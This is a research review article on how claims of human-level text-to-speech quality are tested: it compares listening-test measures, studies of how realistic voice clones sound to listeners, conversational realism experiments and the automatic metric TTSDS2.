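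Cutting sentences out of context can make human recordings look worse and hide a system's mistakes. A system that always gives a plausible neutral reading could do very well on 50 separate sentences and still be tiresome or confusing over a whole chapter. Tan and colleagues list long audiobooks, expressive voices and singing as harder cases for later work.

*MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, includes a much more demanding baseline. Professional actors recorded 100 lines chosen for paralanguage, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the words, such as emotion. Ten expert annotators rated these recordings and two synthetic versions from 1 to 5.

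| Voice | Conveyed the intended cue | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional actors | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| ElevenLabs, a commercial TTS system | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| CosyVoice, an open-source TTS system | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The actors led ElevenLabs by 1.2 points on naturalness, far more than the gaps in the parity claims. The lines were deliberately hard for TTS, since the written words may not reveal the emotion, and expert annotators may be more critical than the public. Both TTS systems also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the choice of baseline clearly matters, because a system that matches a volunteer reading audiobooks at home may not match an actor conveying an emotion such as worry.

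### The case for the NaturalSpeech rule

Despite its faults, the rule improved on earlier practice. It is explicit, so other researchers can repeat the test and argue about its conditions, which they can't do when a paper only reports a MOS "close to human". It is stricter than a MOS comparison, which VITS would have passed. It also allows for chance, whereas a system can meet or miss the VALL-E 2 naturalness requirement because its average happens to fall just above or below 0.

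Tan and colleagues also limit their claim to LJSpeech. They write that human-level quality there means only that listeners' scores did not separate the system from human speech, not that a system can "surpass or replace human". The scope of the claim affects the margin of error. If the claim covered only the 50 sentences in the listening test, differences between sentences would no longer add uncertainty, and the margin in the invented example would shrink from ±0.17 to ±0.12. But the LJSpeech test set has 500 sentences, and most readers will take "human-level" to cover sentences that nobody has tested.

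The NaturalSpeech experiment partly meets the ITU's demand for sensitivity, although the rule does not require this. The same procedure, with the same numbers of sentences and judges, detected a gap of 0.19 for VITS, so the judges could hear differences of that size. If their ratings varied as in the invented example, the VITS result would still be significant after allowing for shared sentences and listeners, though only just (p ≈ 0.03). On the same assumption, the NaturalSpeech result rules out a gap as large as FastSpeech 2's 0.30, but not a gap of 0.10.

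## Do the scores track perceived realism?

In the tests behind claims of human-level speech, listeners judge which clip is better or how natural a clip sounds, but rarely whether a person is speaking. Readers often assume that a MUSHRA score near the recording's, or a CMOS near 0, means listeners think they are hearing a person. The little direct evidence suggests that the scores identify very good and very bad systems but are a poor guide to the ones in between.

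### How a good score and a human sound come apart

A synthetic clip can do well in a comparison because it is cleaner than the recording. Suppose the recording has a background hum and the synthetic clip doesn't, but the synthetic voice ends each phrase with a faint metallic ring. Listeners might decide the two flaws are equally bad and rate the clips as equal, which gives a CMOS of 0. If they were asked which clip was a real person speaking, most would choose the recording.

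The ring might also lower the clip's MUSHRA score by only five points out of 100, yet decide the answer when a listener has to choose between "human" and "machine". Listeners who know they are rating synthetic speech may give a clip 5 out of 5 for naturalness and mean that it is very good for a computer.

Listeners can evidently think well of a voice that doesn't sound real to them. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 people rated 40 human voices and 40 voices invented by an ElevenLabs tool. Before they knew that any were synthetic, they rated the invented voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100). After learning that some were synthetic, they rated how real each voice sounded, and the invented voices averaged 44.7 against 64.0 for the human ones. The favourable ratings were for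 trustworthiness, which is not the same as quality.

### The wording of the question

*Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from Interspeech and a speech synthesis workshop in 2021 and 2022. Most authors did not report the labels on their scale, the size of its steps or their instructions to listeners, and those who did made different choices. In many papers it is unclear whether listeners rated naturalness or overall quality, and asking for one instead of the other changes the scores.

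Cooper and colleagues add that researchers often say they tested naturalness when the question on the listener's screen used other words. F5-TTS scored higher than the recordings on overall quality in its developers' test and lower than them on naturalness in the independent one. The two tests differed in many other ways, so the wording is only one possible cause. Neither result shows how many listeners thought F5-TTS was a person.

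The form of the answer seems to matter less when the question is about realism. In a pilot, Lavan and colleagues gave 15 people a slider from "not real at all" to "extremely real" and 13 others a slider from "sounds AI-generated" to "sounds human". Everyone then classified the clips as human or AI. The clips' average scores on the three measures all correlated with one another above 0.7. A 100-point scale can therefore measure realism reasonably well if the experimenter asks about realism.

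### Sentences, paragraphs and context

Most listening tests use single sentences, although people usually hear synthetic speech in longer stretches. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues at Google, 2019) tested whether the difference matters. Listeners rated human and synthetic readings of 103 news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The readings were presented as separate sentences, as whole paragraphs, and as sentences preceded by the one before them in the text.

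Human speech scored higher in paragraphs than in separate sentences, while synthetic speech scored lower, so the gap between them was wider for paragraphs. The researchers suggest that the worst moment in a clip lowers its rating, and a longer clip has more chances of a bad one. The synthetic voice also read each sentence without regard to the previous one, a fault listeners can't hear when sentences are played separately.

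The sentence played beforehand had an even stranger effect. Listeners rated the same synthetic sentences higher after a synthetic sentence than after a human one. In news reading, synthetic speech that followed human speech got the lowest scores in the experiment. The researchers also tested two-person conversations:

| Speech rated | Heard alone | After a synthetic turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.6 to 4.7 | |
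| Synthetic | 3.8 to 4.0 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The synthetic voice came much closer to the human score after a synthetic turn, although the system ignored context. Part of the rise may come from a change in the question, since listeners rated naturalness for turns heard alone and appropriateness for turns heard in context. But the question was the same after human and synthetic turns, and the scores still differed. Listeners seem to have based their ratings partly on how well the second voice matched the quality of the first.

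Ratings of single sentences also predicted the ratings of their paragraphs poorly, with a correlation of about 0.30 for the average sentence and 0.35 for the best one. Noise probably explains some of this weakness, because each clip had only eight ratings. If half of the variation in both sets of averages were noise, a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.5, and the true correlations would be nearer 0.6 or 0.7. Even then, someone choosing a voice for audiobooks would learn more from a test with paragraphs.

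### Asking whether a person is speaking

*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measures realism with the Human Fooling Rate. A listener hears one clip and decides whether it came from a person or a TTS system, and the rate is the percentage of judgements in which listeners called the clip human. The researchers recruited 135 native speakers of American English, and at least 30 people judged each system on 30 sentences.

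On three public collections of read speech, listeners called the human recordings human 74% of the time. The instructions listed faults to listen for, such as a robotic voice or odd pauses, which may have made people more suspicious. On LJSpeech, listeners called StyleTTS 2's speech human 61% of the time, against 78% for the recordings, although the model was trained on that collection and its developers reported that it surpassed the recordings.

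The researchers also collected MUSHRA scores for seven systems imitating professional actors in expressive conversation. The last column below comes from a separate CMOS test by Minixhofer and colleagues, which did not include the two commercial systems.

| | Called human | MUSHRA | CMOS, separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71.5% | 85.4 | |
| Human recordings | 70.7% | 74.8 | 0.00 |
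| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 69.9% | 80.4 | |
| F5-TTS | 50.3% | 70.8 | -0.34 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 44.6% | 68.2 | -0.57 |
| XTTS | 41.8% | 76.6 | -0.73 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 38.6% | 71.2 | -0.66 |
| VoiceCraft | 30.5% | 49.0 | -0.44 |

The two most convincing systems had the highest MUSHRA scores and the least convincing had the lowest. Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between MUSHRA score and fooling rate is 0.71. But among the four systems in the middle, the two with the higher MUSHRA scores fooled fewer people than the other two. XTTS also scored above the human recordings in MUSHRA, although listeners took it for a person far less often.

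The recording scored below three of the systems, although nothing could match the reference more closely. Varadhan and colleagues suggest that a system can earn a high MUSHRA score by closely matching the reference, but that doesn't explain these results well. Listeners may have preferred the cleaner or livelier sound of those three systems.

In a follow-up, 15 listeners ticked the faults that made each voice sound artificial. For the open-source systems, they ticked a digital-sounding voice 36% of the time, unnatural pauses 23% and flat delivery 21%. For the commercial systems, the figures were 9%, 7% and 5%, close to those for the human recordings. Listeners in a quality test should notice a digital sound, so those in the MUSHRA test may have heard it but deducted only a few points for it.

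CMOS seems to follow the fooling rate even less closely. VoiceCraft has the second-best CMOS of the five open-source systems but the lowest fooling rate. But the two experiments used different listeners, speakers and sentences, and five systems are too few to establish a pattern. No published study seems to have collected CMOS ratings and real-or-synthetic judgements on the same clips. Adding the judgements would take little listening time, since Varadhan and colleagues' listeners took about 24 seconds per clip for the fooling test, compared with 42 for MUSHRA.

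The study's margins of error, at most 3.27 percentage points for the read speech, are also too narrow because they don't account for judgements sharing listeners and sentences. Small differences in fooling rate may be due to chance.

### One company's clones in three tests

A fooling rate depends on how willing listeners are to say "human". Someone who calls every clip human is fooled 100% of the time but has not shown that the synthetic speech is good. Psychologists therefore use a measure called d′ (d-prime), which compares the answers for synthetic clips with those for recordings:

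d′ = z(share of recordings called human) - z(share of synthetic clips called human)

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that listeners can't tell the two apart. With a d′ of 1, a listener who leans neither way gets about 69% of answers right.

Three research groups have tested voices cloned with ElevenLabs. In addition to the two studies already described, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 volunteers and had 300 people judge the results one clip at a time. The d′ values here come from each study's average percentages:

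| | Speakers | Recordings called human | Clones called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 220 volunteers recording themselves through a website | 67% | 39% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | 40 readers from the VCTK collection | 62% | 58% | 0.10 |
| Varadhan and colleagues | Two voices from a collection of professional actors | 71% | 70% | 0.02 |

The company's name is the same in each row, but listeners could clearly spot some clones in the first test and almost none in the other two. Barrington and colleagues made each clone from the speaker's first two recorded answers, while Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of speech per person. Lavan's team also regenerated clips with obvious flaws, and removed breaths and background noise from both the human and synthetic clips. Removing these sounds from both made the comparison fair, but listeners might have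 used them to recognize human speech. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, and Lavan's clips were single scripted sentences.

Lavan and colleagues found no significant difference between clones and recordings in that test. This result is more informative than most findings of no difference because the scatter in listeners' d′ values puts the 95% interval for the true average at only about -0.02 to 0.22. The upper limit corresponds to 54% correct answers, so people could do little better than guess on short, cleaned-up sentences.

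A clone can also sound like the right person without sounding real. In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener said yes for 83% of pairs made up of a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and for 11% of pairs with two different real people. Yet listeners asked whether a clip was real identified 61% of the clones as fake. A high similarity score in a TTS paper is therefore weak evidence of realism.

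### Realism judgements shift too

Real-or-synthetic tests have some of the same weaknesses as MOS and MUSHRA, including that results depend on the other clips in the test. In two experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners heard identical human recordings. They called them human 81% of the time when the other clips were the invented voices, but only 62% of the time when they were the more convincing clones. In a third experiment with all three kinds of voice, the figure was 72%. The slider ratings fell much less between the first two experiments, from 64.0 to 57.6.

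A researcher could exploit this effect. If listeners judge a system to be human 60% of the time, it will look about equal to the real recordings in a test where the recordings are judged human 62% of the time, and far behind in one where that figure is 81%. Readers need to know the recordings' rate in the same test and which other voices the listeners heard.

Listeners also seem to be growing more suspicious of real speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong analysed the judgements of 1,768 people on speech from 138 synthesis systems. Listeners recognized 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in 2021, while their success with synthetic clips hardly changed (71.2% against 72.9%). The systems in the test had also changed, so the two years are not strictly comparable. But if people become less likely to believe that real speech is real, the gap between recordings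 and synthetic speech will shrink even if the synthetic speech stays the same.

The subject of a clip can also matter. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which college students' answers varied when the material had political connotations. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which current systems can imitate. People who consistently do worse than guessing can hear a difference between the clips but draw the wrong conclusion from it. With only 16 clips, though, a few misleading ones could have produced the result.

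Listeners' brains may also register differences that their answers don't show. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how people's brains responded to synthetic and real voices but did not improve their judgements. Whether synthetic speech counts as "indistinguishable" therefore depends on whether the test measures choices or brain activity. Choices are the relevant measure of perceived realism.

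### Realism in conversation

A voice that passes for human in one sentence may not do so in a conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech-to-speech systems, AI models that listen and reply aloud. They told some systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother, and discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI. On a gaming website, 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between two humans, and judged whether the second speaker was a person.

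Players judged the human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They judged the nine systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. The test also included written dialogues read aloud by two TTS systems, and players took about 36% of these for human conversation, a higher share than for any of the nine systems. This suggests that the nine systems had problems beyond the sound of their voices.

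In ratings of 18 separate qualities, the systems came close to people on logic, memory and pronunciation but did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion. They also rarely used fillers such as "um", and they agreed with or thanked the other speaker too much, for example by calling a five-day trip to Korea a "fantastic choice". Listeners wouldn't notice that last fault in a MUSHRA test, because every clip on a page contains the same words. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

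The players listened to recordings and never spoke to the systems. The researchers had also evened out the pauses between speakers and left out many human conversations with interruptions, so a slow reply couldn't reveal a machine. A research blog, Lancaster University's *Ignore all previous instructions…*, describes AI voices as convincing in monologues such as voice notes but liable to leave suspicious gaps before answering in a live call. Even so, a radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that a caller was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

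### Is a careful comparison enough?

Under the NaturalSpeech rule, a careful comparison with recordings is enough to establish human-level quality. A good argument for this is that listeners who can hear no difference between a clip and a recording have no reason to call one a person and the other a machine. A comparison is also more sensitive than a question about a single clip, and public suspicion of recorded voices should affect it less.

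But an average of 0 can also come from differences that cancel out. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the paired clips and asking "Which of these is a person?" Guessing would give 50%, and a generally suspicious listener would have no advantage, because one of the two clips is always real. Given XTTS's d′ of about 0.75 on the actors' voices, standard theory predicts that listeners would pick the person about 70% of the time. A developer could then run an equivalence test against 50%.

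### Testing for a particular use

Cooper and colleagues argue that an evaluation should test the claim a paper makes and reflect how people will use the system. If a voice is for language learners, for example, language learners should take part. Cooper and colleagues accept tests that researchers design themselves, as long as the researchers justify and validate them. Clark and colleagues' results support the point about use, since the same synthetic sentences got different scores depending on what came before them.

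Perceived realism isn't always the goal. A blind person using a screen reader may care more about clarity at high speed than about whether the voice could pass for human. A company that does want to know whether callers will mistake its phone agent for an employee needs to test it on live calls, since a high naturalness score for isolated sentences is a poor substitute.

The objection to testing speech for one use is that the results reveal little about others, and a developer could choose the use that makes its system look best. Research groups working on general-purpose speech would also lose a common measure, though a limited one, since MOS values from different papers are not comparable anyway. One compromise is to ask several specific questions about each clip. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators, uses ten dimensions, including whether each word has the right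 sounds, how the pitch rises and falls, and whether the speed suits the sentence. A developer could look at the dimensions that matter for a particular product.

### A measure that doesn't run out of scale

A third approach is to look for a measure that can still separate systems when listeners' ratings bunch at the top. TTSDS2, the automatic measure by Minixhofer and colleagues, is an example. It takes features such as pitch and speaking rate from a collection of synthetic clips and compares their distribution with that of real speech and with that of noise. The distance between two distributions is, roughly, the least work needed to reshape one into the other. The score for each feature is

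100 × distance to noise / (distance to real speech + distance to noise)

TTSDS2 averages these scores within four groups (general resemblance to speech, speaker, prosody and intelligibility) and then averages the groups. It needs no listeners, so it is easy to repeat. The researchers use it for a benchmark in 14 languages, and designed the process to be rerun with recent recordings that the systems haven't trained on.

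Across the four kinds of English speech, TTSDS2's rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.75 with MOS and between 0.50 and 0.71 with CMOS. The same four of the 20 systems scored highest on TTSDS2 and in both listening tests, though Vevo was fourth on TTSDS2 and first on CMOS. Only NaturalSpeech 2 was in the bottom three on all three measures. TTSDS2 does not detect when a system doesn't say the words in the script.

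TTSDS2 scores also crowd together at the top. If a system's distance to real speech is 1 and its distance to noise is 9, it scores 90, and halving the distance to real speech raises the score only to about 95. In the published results, 20 systems that listeners rated from 1.98 to 3.41 out of 5 scored between 81.7 and 91.8, while real speech scored 93.2. If a future system matched real speech on all the features, TTSDS2 could not distinguish the two, even if listeners could still hear a fault.

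A more sensitive program could have the opposite problem. Li and colleagues trained an AI model to tell human speakers from machines in their recorded conversations, and it was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the human players. Such a program might keep distinguishing between systems long after people had stopped hearing any difference. That would be useful for detecting fraud, but the score would no longer indicate whether a listener would take the voice for a person.
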